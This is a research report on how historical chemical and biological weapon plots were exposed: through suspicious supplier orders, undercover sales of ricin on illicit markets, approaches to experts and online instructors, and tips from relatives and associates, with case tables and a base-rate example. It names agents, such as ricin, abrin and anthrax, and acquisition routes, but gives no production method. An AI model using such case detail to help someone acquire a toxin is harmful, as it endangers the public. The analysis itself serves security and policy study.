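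The court's findings do not resolve the disagreement. In March 2020 the higher regional court in Düsseldorf convicted H. of producing a biological weapon and preparing a serious act of violence, and sentenced him to ten years. A court spokesman confirmed that H. had ordered castor seeds and other materials on the internet, according to The Local. H. denied planning an attack. The National's *German court convicts ISIS-inspired terrorist of biological bomb plot* reports his claim that he wanted to practice for the day he joined Islamic State, which the judges did not believe. The court tried his wife, Yasmin H., separately and sentenced her to eight years for helping him.

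About four weeks passed between the order and the raid, and H. produced the ricin in that time. In the 1984 case, the FBI replaced the second shipment before it left the supplier. In Cologne, the seeds had already arrived, and the authorities had to establish that one buyer of a common product was dangerous.

### Illicit online markets

Orders on illicit online markets have exposed several buyers, because the police arrest sellers and also pose as them. Real sellers are unlikely to call the police, since they are breaking the law too.

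The FBI noticed Ryan Chamberlain, a San Francisco man later arrested over abrin, while monitoring a marketplace for guns, drugs and poisons, according to the Associated Press (2016). The FBI's search warrant affidavit cited witnesses who said they had shipped him abrin, according to NBC Bay Area. Another press account, *FBI Alleges San Francisco PR Consultant Bought Toxins on the Darknet*, quotes the warrant's statement that "a series of tips and arrests" had led agents to his home. These accounts suggest that the FBI caught sellers first and learned about their customers from them. Sellers may name customers after an arrest whom they would not have reported otherwise.

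Uncovering a plot through an order can be slow. In the Chamberlain case, Reuters (2014) describes an investigation that lasted months, and Courthouse News reports weeks of surveillance. Chamberlain fled when agents searched his apartment, and they arrested him in June 2014 after a three-day manhunt.

Chamberlain said he had wanted the abrin to ease the suffering of cancer patients. As with Harris, prosecutors could not easily show otherwise, but the law had changed. SFBay's *Ryan Chamberlain pleads guilty to two serious charges* reports that they dropped four counts, including the charges that he held poisons for use as weapons. He pleaded guilty to possessing an unregistered toxin and a pistol with its serial number removed, and the judge sentenced him to 30 months. Twenty years earlier, a man who had a similar substance but no proven purpose might have faced only a fraud charge, and only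 if he had lied to the seller.

Mohammed Ali, a computer programmer from Liverpool, contacted an American seller in January 2015 and agreed to buy ricin. The BBC's *Breaking Bad fan jailed over Dark Web ricin plot* reports that the seller was an FBI agent, who sent him a harmless powder. British police arrested Ali in February. The attempted purchase appears to have exposed him, since he had approached the seller himself.

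A jury convicted Ali of attempting to possess a chemical weapon, which is how British prosecutors classified ricin. He said a television drama had made him curious. The judge accepted that there was no evidence of a planned terrorist attack or poisoning, according to CTV News' *Man convicted after Breaking Bad-inspired attempt to buy ricin*, but sentenced him to eight years. The Independent's *Man jailed for trying to buy ricin online* describes a to-do list on which Ali had written "paid ricin guy" and "get pet to murder." The court later refused him permission to appeal against his conviction and sentence, the Law Gazette reports.

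An undercover seller can learn things that an ordinary supplier would not. Steve Kim, a Californian who tried to buy ricin online, told an undercover FBI operative how much his intended victim weighed, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office in Los Angeles. He admitted that he wanted the ricin as a weapon and was sentenced to 42 months in prison. In New York, prosecutors used Cheng Le's own words about wanting an easy way to kill, and the judge sentenced him to 16 years, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office there. The Record's *Man sentenced to prison after attempting to buy a neurotoxin* reports a 12-year sentence for Jason Siesser, a Missouri man who tried to buy a poisonous chemical during an undercover FBI operation. Nobody had collected such evidence of intent when Harris ordered his bacteria, because the collection had no reason to ask him about an intended victim.

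These convictions are weaker evidence of how dangerous the buyers were, because the police supplied the seller. They show that someone was willing to buy poison, but not that he could have found a real source or used what he received. Binder found that sting operations had revealed relatively few plots, although undercover sales make headlines.

### The item, the buyer's identity and the buyer's behavior

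| Buyer | What he sought | Who noticed | What raised the alarm | Result in court |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birch and Cahoon, 1984 | Tetanus and botulism bacteria | The owner of the firm they impersonated | An invoice for goods the firm had not ordered | Guilty pleas to fraud; $1,000 fines |
| Harris, 1995 | Plague bacteria | An employee of the collection | His telephone call about the delivery | Guilty plea to wire fraud; probation |
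| Bachner, 2008 | Puffer-fish toxin | Probably the supplier | Unclear; he had posed as a doctor | Guilty plea to possession for use as a weapon; 92 months |
| Chamberlain, 2014 | Abrin | The FBI, with help from sellers | Purchases on a monitored illicit market | Guilty plea to unregistered possession; 30 months |
| Ali, 2015 | Ricin | An undercover FBI agent | The request itself | Conviction for attempted possession; eight years |
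| Sief Allah H., 2018 | Castor seeds | Intelligence services | The purchase, combined with suspected links to Islamic State | Conviction for producing a biological weapon; ten years |

The item ordered was enough by itself to raise the alarm only on illicit markets, where asking an anonymous seller for ricin gives the police a reason to investigate. Lawful suppliers sell dangerous materials to qualified customers as part of their work. The American Type Culture Collection existed to provide microbes to laboratories, so an order for plague bacteria called for care but did not prove a crime.

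For this reason, lawful suppliers of dangerous materials rely heavily on knowing who the buyer is. Harris, Bachner, Birch and Cahoon all lied about who they were because the seller would deal only with professionals. Such a restriction is useful even when it fails to stop the sale, because it forces an unqualified buyer to make a false statement that someone may check, as Julien did, and that prosecutors can later use. In both cases involving the culture collection, the courts convicted people only for the lie.

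Identity checks did not stop the first order in 1984 or Harris's shipment in time. They also do little against a buyer with real qualifications. In May 1995, Michael Just, a British microbiology graduate, obtained a disease-causing bacterium from a catalog supplier and used it to blackmail dairies. Carus records that police caught him when he tried to withdraw the money.

Harris is the clearest example of a buyer whose behavior gave him away. The collection had already seen the name of the bacterium and his credentials, and his telephone call was the only new information. He was asking about a parcel, so a chatbot that answered all his scientific questions would not have removed his reason for calling. As far as the published accounts show, a request to the seller for technical advice did not raise the alarm in any of the other five cases either.

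### Orders for ordinary materials

All three clues are weaker when the material is ordinary. Many people buy castor seeds, and sellers do not ask for credentials, so a buyer does not have to tell a lie that someone could discover, such as claiming to be a doctor. Only the buyer's behavior is left as a clue, and it is harder to interpret among thousands of innocent customers, some of whom will also behave oddly.

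An invented example shows how large the difference is. Suppose that a clue, such as an evasive answer, appears in 90 percent of orders from plotters and 1 percent of orders from everyone else. One supplier sells a restricted microbe and receives 200 orders, one of them from a plotter. Another sells a common seed and receives 100,000 orders, again with one from a plotter. The chance that a suspicious order really comes from a plotter is:

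expected suspicious orders from plotters ÷ all expected suspicious orders

| Material | Suspicious orders from plotters | Suspicious orders from others | Chance that a suspicious order is a plotter's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted microbe | 0.9 | About 2 | About 1 in 3 |
| Common seed | 0.9 | About 1,000 | About 1 in 1,100 |

A customer's evasiveness is an equally good clue in both businesses. The first supplier should call the police. But if the second reports every evasive customer, the police will receive about a thousand false alarms for each plotter and will probably stop reading the reports.

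More information about the buyer can make the problem manageable. If only a handful of the seed's 100,000 buyers are in contact with a terrorist group, an order from one of them deserves immediate attention. This is probably what happened in Cologne, whichever fact reached the authorities first. The order looked dangerous only to someone who had both the shop's information about the seeds and the intelligence services' information about the man. Discovering a plot this way depends more on surveillance of people than on alert sellers, and it offers little protection against a buyer no agency has heard of.

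Sellers of ordinary goods can still notice an unusual customer. A scientific supplier reported Khalid Aldawsari, the Texas student who plotted a bombing, without help from an intelligence service. But he stood out as a private buyer because the company sold mainly to laboratories and businesses, whereas a garden shop has no typical customer to compare a buyer with.

Small obstacles can also change a plotter's plans without exposing him. Carus describes Doug Gustafson, an American who wanted to kill a witness in his murder case and discussed ricin with his sister. By Gustafson's account, she found that local nurseries could supply castor plants only by special order. There is no record that any nursery became suspicious. The family gave up on ricin and instead sent a letter bomb, which killed the witness's father.

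## When did seeking expert help give a plot away?

The published cases give little evidence that scientists exposed many plots, even though a plotter who asks a chemist or microbiologist for help has to reveal part of his plan to someone who can understand it. Some plotters found experts who were willing to help, and one laboratory worker who refused apparently told nobody. The clearest example of a helper going to the police involves a man who wrote manuals on killing. In recent cases the helper has more often been a militant sending instructions over the internet, and intelligence services seem to have already been watching some of those exchanges.

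A helper can expose a plot by reporting the request, by already being under surveillance when the plotter contacts him, or by leaving records that someone finds later.

### Why plotters look for help

START's database covers 541 people who used, or tried to use, chemical, biological or radiological materials between 1932 and 2024. Of the 148 whose education START could establish, 105 had at least some university education, including 54 who had done some postgraduate study. These figures seem at first to contradict Binder's view that few of the perpetrators had relevant skills.

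But START could not establish the education of the other 393, so the share with some university education could be anywhere from 19 percent, if none of them went, to 92 percent, if all of them did. It is probably well below the 71 percent found among the known cases, because a reporter is more likely to mention that a suspect has a doctorate than that he left school at 16. A degree is also a poor measure of relevant skill. Medicine, including pharmacology, was the most common field among those with identifiable backgrounds, and few doctors have ever grown a pathogen in quantity or made a toxic chemical.

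Poisoners also don't always need expert help. Binder identifies 12 individuals whose attacks each killed at least five people, for a total of 203 deaths. All 12 had criminal motives, and only one is known to have had an advanced education.

Living organisms are harder for an untrained person to obtain and handle. In 23 of the 180 cases that Carus could confirm, the perpetrators had some scientific or medical training, and in 36 they apparently had none. He could not tell in the remaining 121, most of which were anthrax hoaxes. The untrained perpetrators obtained a biological agent in only about six of their 36 cases. Carus also noticed that small groups tended to have one technically skilled member, whom the others directed or supported. A group without such a member has a reason to look for one, whereas Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that released sarin in the Tokyo subway, had its own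 scientists.

In April 1999, Ayman al-Zawahiri, then al-Qaeda's second-in-command, wrote to the group's military chief, Muhammad Atef, that "looking for a specialist is the fastest, safest, and cheapest way," according to CTC at West Point's *Revisiting al-Qa`ida's Anthrax Program*.

### An author who told the police

William Chanslor, a lawyer in Houston, wanted to poison his wife, who was paralyzed from the waist down after a stroke. In 1981 he advertised under a false name in paramilitary magazines for an expert in poisons. In the same magazines he saw an advertisement for a series of books by John Minnery, a Canadian, on methods of killing. He bought the books and then contacted Minnery.

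Carus records about six telephone conversations between Chanslor and Minnery from October 1981 to April 1982. Chanslor at first seemed interested in killing animals. Later he told Minnery that he intended to murder a partially paralyzed 42-year-old woman, and asked for help getting poison. Minnery was alarmed and told the Ontario police.

The police recorded at least one of the calls but knew only that the caller was in Texas. In April 1982 Minnery met Chanslor in a lounge at Toronto airport and brought an undercover officer, who posed as a supplier. Afterwards the police took Chanslor's fingerprints from a glass and identified him. About two weeks later the same officer flew to Houston and sold him two harmless tablets, claiming they were ricin, while the local police filmed the meeting. They arrested Chanslor when he left.

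A jury convicted Chanslor that August and gave him three years in prison. He said his wife had wanted to die. An appeals court overturned the conviction because the judge should have let the jury consider the lesser offense of aiding a suicide. Chanslor then pleaded guilty and received probation.

The request for help clearly exposed this plot, because the police did not know Chanslor's name until after Minnery's report. Minnery seems to have been alarmed more by the intended victim than by any technical question. He had published books about killing people, so a reader's curiosity about poisons would hardly have surprised him. He was also not a scientist, and Chanslor had chosen him because he seemed unlikely to object.

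### The alleged approach to Fort Detrick

A better-known story concerns the Weather Underground, a radical American antiwar group. In November 1970, the newspaper columnist Jack Anderson reported that the group was trying to get disease-causing organisms from Fort Detrick, the US Army's biological warfare research center in Maryland. The plan supposedly depended on an officer stationed there.

Anderson reportedly relied on intelligence from the US Customs Bureau. Carus traces that intelligence to an informant, who told Customs about two conversations with a drug dealer said to associate with some of the Weathermen. In the first, the dealer asked about bacteria that could incapacitate a city's population for about a week. He also asked the informant to approach an officer he knew at Fort Detrick, who was allegedly gay, and mentioned blackmail as a way to make him cooperate. A few days later,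 in the second conversation, the dealer suggested collecting pictures and records to use against the officer.

The alarm therefore came from a go-between, not from anyone at Fort Detrick. Carus's account does not indicate that anyone ever approached the officer. The evidence about the group was also thin. Customs had one man's report of what a second man had said about the intentions of others, and the dealer said he had merely been discussing the possibility with some Weathermen.

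After Anderson's column appeared, the Army confirmed that it had received a warning about such a plot. It said the warning came from Customs and relied on an informant, so the confirmation shows only that the report existed. Carus nevertheless counts the episode among his substantiated terrorist cases because the press accounts drew on information released by law enforcement officials. Elsewhere in the same survey, he writes only that the group "may have initiated a plot." A later encyclopedia entry, Muldoon's *Weather Underground* (2011), concluded that there is no evidence that the group tried to acquire biological agents in 1970 or ever sought weapons of mass destruction.

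Muldoon's verdict fits the known facts better, although a few members may well have had the conversation the dealer described. Either way, the story is not evidence that approaching a scientist exposes a plot, because an informant exposed this one, if there was one, before any approach took place.

### Rauf Ahmad and al-Qaeda's search for a microbiologist

Al-Qaeda's al-Zawahiri and Atef started a small chemical and biological weapons program in May 1999, with a budget of a few thousand dollars. A message the next month urged a search for qualified people in educational institutions, and they recruited Abdur Rauf Ahmad, a Pakistani microbiologist who worked for a government research council. According to *A Review of the Question of Weapons of Mass Destruction (WMD) Terrorism* (Leitenberg, 2018), al-Qaeda paid him to buy equipment in Europe and to obtain a disease-causing strain of the anthrax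 bacterium.

Rauf described his progress in letters to al-Zawahiri. In the first, written in Europe in 1999, he claimed to have attended a conference on biological agents, or at least to have obtained information about it. He also claimed to have visited a high-containment laboratory, apparently in Britain, and complained that he had too little money. He wrote the second letter on Society for Applied Microbiology letterhead. By then he had not obtained the strain or any anthrax vaccine, and he wanted more money to try another country.

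If the letters are accurate, several European scientists met Rauf or heard from him while he was working for al-Qaeda. Neither Leitenberg nor CTC at West Point mentions any of them reporting him. This is not surprising, because Rauf was a real microbiologist with a real employer, and microbiologists often attend conferences and visit laboratories. Larry Wayne Harris, by contrast, gave himself away on the telephone because he didn't sound like the laboratory customer he claimed to be. Someone may have turned down a request from Rauf for the bacterium, which would help explain why he failed, but a refusal would have obstructed the plan without exposing it.

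His role came to light mainly through the letters, which turned up after the US-led invasion of Afghanistan in October 2001, among papers at a laboratory under construction near Kandahar and at an al-Qaeda training camp nearby. Alan Cullison, a *Wall Street Journal* reporter, separately bought two computers in Kabul that the seller said had been stolen from Atef's office. One contained the program's messages. The discoveries led a US government commission on intelligence about weapons of mass destruction to conclude in 2005 that al-Qaeda's biological program had been further ahead than the intelligence agencies had first estimated.

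The effort had already failed by the time anyone outside al-Qaeda read the letters. Al-Zawahiri, unhappy with Rauf's results and attitude, had dropped him in 2000. Pakistan's intelligence service arrested Rauf in December 2001 and released him in 2003, citing insufficient evidence that he had supported al-Qaeda. Investigators learned a great deal about the program from the records, but the records did not lead to a conviction and would have come too late to stop an attack in 2000.

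Al-Qaeda then turned to Jemaah Islamiyah, an allied militant group in Southeast Asia, which supplied Yazid Sufaat, a Malaysian former army captain. Leitenberg considers him unqualified. Sufaat had a bachelor's degree, and his laboratory experience consisted of routine blood and urine tests. After the invasion forced him to leave Kandahar, he tried to restart the work in Indonesia, where he approached an employee in an institute's microbiology division. The employee, a relative of Jemaah Islamiyah's operational leader, Hambali, refused to cooperate.

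This refusal is the closest al-Qaeda's program came to prompting a scientist to raise the alarm, but CTC at West Point mentions no report to the authorities. Its account of the refusal comes from interviews with members of the intelligence service that arrested and questioned Sufaat and Hambali, so the episode may be public only because the plotters disclosed it. The man may have stayed silent because a report to the police could have put his relative in prison. Malaysian police arrested Sufaat in December 2001, and the government held him for almost seven years.

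### Experts who agreed to help

Some experts who were well placed to prevent a murder helped commit it. Carus describes two cases in which a man without the necessary skills recruited a doctor. In 1910, Patrick O'Brien de Lacy had a physician named Pantchenko kill O'Brien de Lacy's brother-in-law with diphtheria toxin that Pantchenko had obtained from a research laboratory in Russia. In India in 1933, Benoyendra Chandra Pandey murdered his brother with plague bacteria that another physician, Taranath Bhatacharya, had cultured for him.

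Leonid Rink was one of a very small group of Soviet chemists who produced the Novichok nerve agents. Leitenberg reports that Rink illegally kept some of the agent and passed a vial to a criminal gang, which used it to assassinate a businessman. The Russian authorities put Rink on trial only after the killing.

Starting in late 2003, an insurgent network in Iraq recruited two chemists, one after the other, to make chemical weapons. Leitenberg judged neither competent, and the effort failed completely. The Iraq Survey Group, the American-led team searching the country for banned weapons, had dismantled the network by June 2004. As far as Leitenberg's account goes, the chemists' lack of skill, rather than their consciences, protected the public.

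These cases overrepresent experts who agreed to help, because an expert who joins a plot may eventually appear in court or in a history of the crime, whereas one who refuses usually leaves no trace. Leitenberg knows of no leak of people or materials to terrorists or other non-state actors from the biological weapons programs of the Soviet Union and Russia, Israel, Iran, China, Iraq or South Africa. Specialists in those programs may have refused requests for help, or nobody may have asked them.

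Some experts offer help without being asked. Two retired Pakistani nuclear scientists offered al-Qaeda their services, although Leitenberg found that their advice did not usefully help its biological work. He counts the recruitment of capable professionals, or an offer of help from them, among the signs that should cause concern about a group. That sign is useful only if someone outside the group sees it, and in al-Qaeda's case most of the evidence surfaced only after the war had begun.

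### Remote instructors

Plotters in more recent jihadist cases have looked elsewhere for help. *Emerging Chemical, Biological, Radiological and Nuclear Threats from Europe's 'Garage Extremists'* (Dass, 2021) describes three phases. At first, organizations such as al-Qaeda ran the work themselves. Later, "virtual planners" in Middle Eastern war zones guided individuals elsewhere through online chats. Most recently, sympathizers with little connection to any organization have encouraged one another. A militant abroad is unlikely to report a plotter to the police, but he may have been an intelligence target for years, in which case contact with him could expose the plot.

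The Sydney cell that switched between chemicals and an aircraft bomb in 2017 belongs to the second phase. Dass writes that two Islamic State operatives in Syria directed the cell's members, the brothers Khaled and Mahmoud Khayat, through the messaging service Telegram. Australian police arrested the brothers at the end of July, a few days after a warning from a foreign intelligence service. Israel later announced that its military intelligence had helped uncover the plot.

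Nobody the brothers had asked for help reported them. The warning most likely came from surveillance of Islamic State's people and communications abroad, although the governments involved have not published the details. The warning was about the plot to bomb an aircraft, and there is no public sign that the chemical plan prompted it. The chemical plot was therefore discovered because the same people were also planning the bombing. In 2019 an Australian court sentenced Khaled to 40 years in prison and Mahmoud to 36.

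In Norway, a 16-year-old boy of Syrian origin made a small amount of nicotine poison in a garage. He had been in contact on Telegram with another Islamic State sympathizer, and the police found that this person had a marked influence on his decisions and preparations. A court convicted the boy in 2021.

The Norwegian contact was an instructor only in a loose sense. According to Dass, investigators believed that the boy had taken his technical knowledge mainly from material he found online, so the contact may have supplied more encouragement than expertise. Dass does not explain how the police first learned of the boy. The messages helped them understand the plot once they had his phone, but may not have led them to him. The police could also have found him through surveillance of the contact, surveillance of the boy or a worried acquaintance.

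In January 2023, German police arrested two Iranian brothers in Castrop-Rauxel on suspicion of planning an Islamist attack with cyanide and ricin. German officials said a foreign security agency had warned them. Press reports identified it as the FBI, which had reportedly gained access to an online chat about making weapons. The first searches found neither poison. A court in Dortmund later convicted one of the brothers over the plan and, according to German press reports, sentenced him to four years.

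If the reports about the chat are right, the search for help exposed this plot more directly than it did the one in Sydney, because the conversation was under surveillance and was about how to carry out an attack. The plot also came to light before the police could find any poison, so much of the case against the plotter had to rest on his own words, as it had in the undercover sales of ricin on illicit markets.

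These cases are too few to show how often remote instructors are under surveillance. Indian police have alleged a link to a handler abroad in a more recent ricin case in Gujarat, so the pattern is not confined to Europe and Australia. Other plotters work without an instructor. Dass notes that the German security services thought Sief Allah H., who made ricin in Cologne in 2018, had probably followed instructions from the internet.

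### Reports, surveillance and records

| Case | Person whose help the plotter sought | How the plot came to light | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chanslor, 1982 | An author of books on killing | The author reported him | Conviction overturned; later guilty plea and probation |
| Weather Underground, 1970 (alleged) | An Army officer, apparently never approached | An informant described a go-between's plan | No established plot |
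| Al-Qaeda, 1999–2001 | Rauf Ahmad, a microbiologist | Letters and computer files found in Afghanistan | Rauf released without a conviction |
| Sydney, 2017 | Islamic State operatives in Syria | A foreign intelligence warning, probably from surveillance of Islamic State | 40 and 36 years in prison |
| Norway, 2021 | An online sympathizer | Unknown | Conviction |
| Castrop-Rauxel, 2023 | Contacts in an online chat | A foreign warning, reportedly from surveillance of the chat | Four years in prison for one brother |

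A helper's report can expose a plotter no agency has heard of, as Minnery's did, but the helper must recognize what the plotter wants, object to it and be willing to go to the police. Surveillance works even when the helper is loyal, but only if an agency already has a reason to watch the helper or the plotter. Neither method works with every helper. The European scientists who dealt with Rauf might have reported a plot if they had recognized one, but presumably no agency was watching them. The operatives in Syria were obvious targets for surveillance but would never have reported anything.

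A record of a request for help can expose a plot even if nobody was suspicious at the time, but only if somebody finds it. Rauf's letters were found only because an army overran the places where al-Qaeda had kept them. Police usually see the messages on a phone only after an arrest, so the messages are not what exposed the phone's owner. Records can still expose other people, since a helper's files may name everyone who wrote to him.

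The three routes would not all disappear if plotters stopped needing technical advice from other people. A chemist whom a plotter never consults would have nothing to report. But the men in Syria gave the Khayat brothers orders as well as technical instructions, and a plotter who wants a militant group's direction or approval still has to contact someone an agency may be watching.

None of the cases described here involves a legitimate scientist who was asked to help with a weapon and reported it to the authorities. Three cases come close. Minnery made a report but was not a scientist. The institute employee in Indonesia refused to help but apparently did not report the request. An employee of the American Type Culture Collection, a scientific supplier, reported Harris, but Harris had asked about a delivery rather than for advice.

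Other examples may exist in police files, because an agency that gets a call from a university has good reason to protect the caller. The shortage of public cases is also weak evidence of what a scientist would do if asked, because nobody has counted the plotters who approached one, and the number may be small. Harris was a laboratory worker himself, Chanslor went to an author of murder manuals rather than a toxicologist, and the plotters in Sydney turned to militants who already shared their aims.

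## When did relatives, friends or accomplices report a plot?

People who knew a plotter personally have exposed several chemical and biological plots, though other associates knew of a plot and kept quiet. In the best-documented cases, none of the people who came forward was helping with the science. Two recruits told the Chicago police about a plan to poison the city's water. In Minnesota, a plotter's wife brought a coffee can containing ricin to a sheriff's office. A Georgetown University student reported a fellow student who had shown him a bag of ricin.

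An associate may learn of a plot because the plotter recruits them, either for skills he lacks or because they share his beliefs. He may also confide in a friend, or someone may live or work close enough to him to see something. An AI model could do some of the work of a person recruited for skills, but the plotter's family, friends and colleagues could still find out about the plot.

### The recruits in Chicago

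In late 1971 two Chicago college students, Steven Pera, 18, and Allen Schwandner, 19, started a group called R.I.S.E. They planned to put typhoid bacteria into the city's water supply. Pera had access to a college laboratory through his biology course. He had also volunteered at a hospital laboratory, which threw him out and destroyed cultures he had been growing for himself. Carus does not mention the hospital telling the police.

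Recruits had to know about the plan because they were to be immunized before the attack so that they would survive it. The police believed the group had seven or eight members. Two had received two injections against typhoid and were due for a third when they went to the police on January 16, 1972. Officers put a heavy guard on the city's two main water treatment plants and arrested Pera and Schwandner two days later. Tests apparently confirmed that the two men had typhoid bacteria at the college laboratory and in Schwandner's apartment.

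Carus writes only that the plan apparently alarmed the two recruits. They had reason to fear for other people, but they may also have feared for themselves, because they had been accepting injections from a group run by two teenagers.

Accounts conflict over what the group believed. The state's attorney called it a white racist organization that meant to found a master race. *The Rise and Fall of R.I.S.E* (Koerner, 2013) quotes a later case study that instead describes an ecological manifesto, in which Schwandner argued that humanity was destroying the planet and that only a small group living in harmony with nature should remain. He reportedly wanted eight couples. In both accounts, he and Pera chose recruits to be the survivors, and there is no sign that they needed the two informants' help to grow bacteria.

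Officials also disagreed about the danger. The police thought the pair were within days of an attack, while the city's water commissioner dismissed the matter as rumor and said there had been "no overt act," according to The Press' *Poison plot alleged* (1972). The bacteria show that the plot was more than rumor, but not that it would have worked. According to the same report, the arrests were based partly on conversations about harming the public, which the recruits most likely disclosed.

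Pera and Schwandner skipped bail and fled to Cuba. Pera later came home and received five years' probation. Carus could not establish what happened to Schwandner, but *Chicagoan Killed in Cuba Jail?* (Petaque and Braden, 1978) reported that hijackers expelled from Cuba said he had died in prison there in 1974 after a beating.

### A friend and a wife in Minnesota

The Minnesota Patriots Council was an anti-government group of tax protesters. In May 1991 Scott Loverink told the Douglas County sheriff's office that Dennis Henderson, a member of the group, and others were talking about bombing a federal building and murdering a deputy with ricin. *Radical Right and Weapons Mass Destruction*, from the Southern Poverty Law Center (SPLC), a civil rights group, describes Loverink as Henderson's friend. Neither this account nor Carus's explains why he went to the authorities.

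His tip started an investigation. The FBI set up a wiretap, which recorded a son of Leroy Wheeler, another member, telling someone that his father had beans and ammunition buried in the yard. An informant said that a third member, Douglas Baker, had put out a contract to kill a deputy US marshal. A year after Loverink's visit, the authorities had heard many such claims but had apparently not obtained any poison.

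In May 1992 Baker's wife, Colette, went to the sheriff's office in Swift County and said that her husband had threatened to kill her with a shotgun and had a substance that could kill on contact. She later brought in a coffee can that held a baby food jar of powder and a note. Carus also lists a container of solvent, while the appeals court's opinion, *U.S. v. Baker*, lists a nail polish bottle of gel and a pair of rubber gloves. Army scientists identified the powder as ricin, and the FBI found Wheeler's fingerprints on the can and inside a glove.

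Colette Baker called the can's contents "Maynard." Loverink testified that Henderson used the same nickname, which came from Maynard Campbell, the man in Oregon who had sold the group its castor beans. Baker and Loverink had gone to different sheriffs a year apart, and both linked the can to the same group of men.

The arrests did not come until August 1994, and Carus found no explanation for the delay. In 1995 a jury convicted Baker and Wheeler, the first people convicted under the Biological Weapons Anti-Terrorism Act of 1989. Each received 33 months in prison. Another jury convicted Henderson and a fourth member, Richard Oelrich, that October. An appeals court later ordered a new trial for Baker because the jury had heard evidence that implicated only Wheeler.

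Prosecutors in Ohio lacked the proof of intent they needed to use this law against Larry Wayne Harris that year. The culture collection that reported him knew what he had ordered but not why. In Minnesota, people close to the plotters had heard them discuss whom to kill, and the note in the can included the words "good hunting." Associates can often provide evidence of intent that sellers rarely have.

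Newspapers could fairly credit either Loverink or Colette Baker with exposing the group. Loverink gave the first signal, and Colette Baker provided the ricin, without which there might have been no convictions. But her husband's violence seems to have prompted her visit at least as much as the poison did, and she might not have handed over the can if he had never threatened her.

### The acquaintance who went to the police in Tennessee

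Demetrius Van Crocker, a farmhand in McKenzie, Tennessee, openly hated the government. Most people who knew him dismissed his talk as ranting, according to the FBI's *Domestic Terrorism* (2006). In 2004 a "concerned citizen" took his plan to blow up a courthouse seriously and called the Tennessee Bureau of Investigation, which called the FBI.

*United States v. Crocker* (2008), a Sixth Circuit appeals court opinion, names the citizen and describes a less direct route. Lynn Adams, who lived in the same town as Crocker, met him in 2002. Crocker told Adams he had once made nitroglycerin and wanted materials to blow up a courthouse or another government building. Adams went to a local drug enforcement officer, who put him in touch with the state bureau and the FBI. Adams had been a deputy sheriff until 1986, which may explain why he knew whom to approach. The court's account is probably more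 reliable because it is more detailed and comes from a contested trial.

The "cooperating witness" in the FBI's article was also Adams, not a second person. He recorded his conversations with Crocker and, in September 2004, introduced him to an undercover agent who claimed to work at a weapons arsenal in Arkansas. Crocker paid $500 toward a supply of the nerve agent sarin. On October 25 he accepted a canister of water and a block of inert explosive in a hotel room, and agents arrested him. A jury convicted him in 2006, and the judge sentenced him to 30 years.

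Adams exposed Crocker, but it is less clear that he exposed a chemical plot. The opinion records talk of bombing a building before the FBI became involved, but none of chemical weapons. According to the FBI's article, the original report was about a "dirty bomb," which spreads radioactive material. Adams told Crocker that his contact could get explosives and nerve gas, and Crocker then asked the agent for nerve gas. Crocker also boasted that he had made mustard agent, but the National Academies found no evidence that he had.

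At trial, Crocker's lawyers argued that the government had entrapped a lonely man who liked to exaggerate. The Memphis Flyer (2006) reported that the judge considered the case for entrapment "thin" but let the jury weigh it. Two weeks before his arrest, Crocker hesitated, saying he didn't know the agent, but he then went ahead. As with the undercover sales on illicit markets, his conviction shows that he was willing to buy sarin, but not that he could have found any without the police.

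The sting in this case began only after an acquaintance of Crocker's had talked to a police officer. A researcher could still reasonably record the case as a sting, and Binder found that stings had revealed relatively few plots.

### A student who spoke and a cousin who waited

In March 2014 Daniel Milzman, a 19-year-old student at Georgetown University in Washington, showed a fellow student a bag of powder in their dormitory and said it was ricin he had made. University staff learned of the student's concern and brought in the police. Investigators searched Milzman's room and found the toxin. As far as the public record shows, no agency had heard of him before then.

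Prosecutors suggested that Milzman might have wanted to poison another student. His lawyers said he was depressed and had meant to kill himself. The student who reported him did not have to know which was true, because either was a good reason to call for help. Milzman pleaded guilty to possessing an unregistered toxin, and the judge sentenced him to a year and a day in prison.

Federal prosecutors said that Thomas Tholen knew about his cousin Roger Bergendorff's ricin and told nobody. Bergendorff had lived for a time at Tholen's home in Utah. In February 2008, while living in a Las Vegas motel, Bergendorff called an ambulance because he was struggling to breathe. The hospital did not discover the ricin, and later tests were inconclusive about whether it had made him ill.

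Bergendorff was still unconscious about two weeks later, so his cousin Tholen, who had kept the secret, came to collect his belongings. Tholen found the ricin in the room and took it to the motel's office, and the staff called the police.

Tholen's motive for handing over the ricin is uncertain, but he may have feared for his own safety or seen no way to dispose of it. He later pleaded guilty to misprision of a felony, which means knowing about a serious crime and concealing it, and received probation. Bergendorff went to prison for three and a half years. He admitted thinking about harming people who had angered him but said he had never acted on those thoughts.

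### Why the associates knew

| Associate | Why they knew | Reason for speaking | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two R.I.S.E. recruits, 1972 | Recruited as like-minded survivors | Alarm at the plan | Arrests in two days |
| Scott Loverink, 1991 | A member's friend; probably told in confidence | Unknown | An investigation and a wiretap |
| Colette Baker, 1992 | Lived with a member | Her husband had threatened her | Arrests after two years |
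| Lynn Adams, 2004 | Crocker told him | Apparently thought the threat was serious | An undercover operation and arrest |
| Thomas Tholen, 2008 | Bergendorff had lived with him | Unclear | A police investigation, after long silence |
| Georgetown student, 2014 | Milzman showed him the ricin | Apparently concern for Milzman or others | A search of Milzman's room |

Nobody in the table learned of a plot because the plotter needed their skills. In other cases, plotters did seek skilled help. The physicians whom murderers recruited in Russia and India took part in the killings, and the microbiology employee whom al-Qaeda's Yazid Sufaat approached in Indonesia refused but apparently didn't report him. These few cases don't support the idea that technical helpers are the associates most likely to report a plot, though a skilled recruit who quietly went to the police might never appear in a public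 account.

An insider exposed at least one other plot by people who shared a belief. In 1997 four people planned to blow up a natural gas plant near Dallas, expecting to release a large amount of poisonous gas. The National Academies report that the authorities learned of the plot from an informant who belonged to the group. A group that recruits believers has to tell them its plans before they can agree to take part, and some turn out not to be committed enough to go along with them.

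People who are told of a plot may not testify about it until years later. Dwayne Kuehl, a Michigan businessman, planned in 1993 to murder a building inspector with ricin, but the police did not arrest him until 1999. A former girlfriend and a former employee testified that he had told them he carried out the attempt. They had since parted ways with him and presumably had less reason to protect him. Carus does not say who first reported him. A jury acquitted Kuehl of attempted murder, and he later pleaded guilty to possessing ricin.

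Employers have exposed plotters too, sometimes through an unrelated offense. The technology company Agilent fired an employee named Olsen for misusing its computers and called the police, who removed glassware and other items from his cubicle. According to the Los Angeles Times (2004), local investigators didn't learn for months that some of the items had tested positive for ricin. Olsen's colleagues knew him for having a spare part for everything, so odd equipment at his desk may not have seemed worth reporting.

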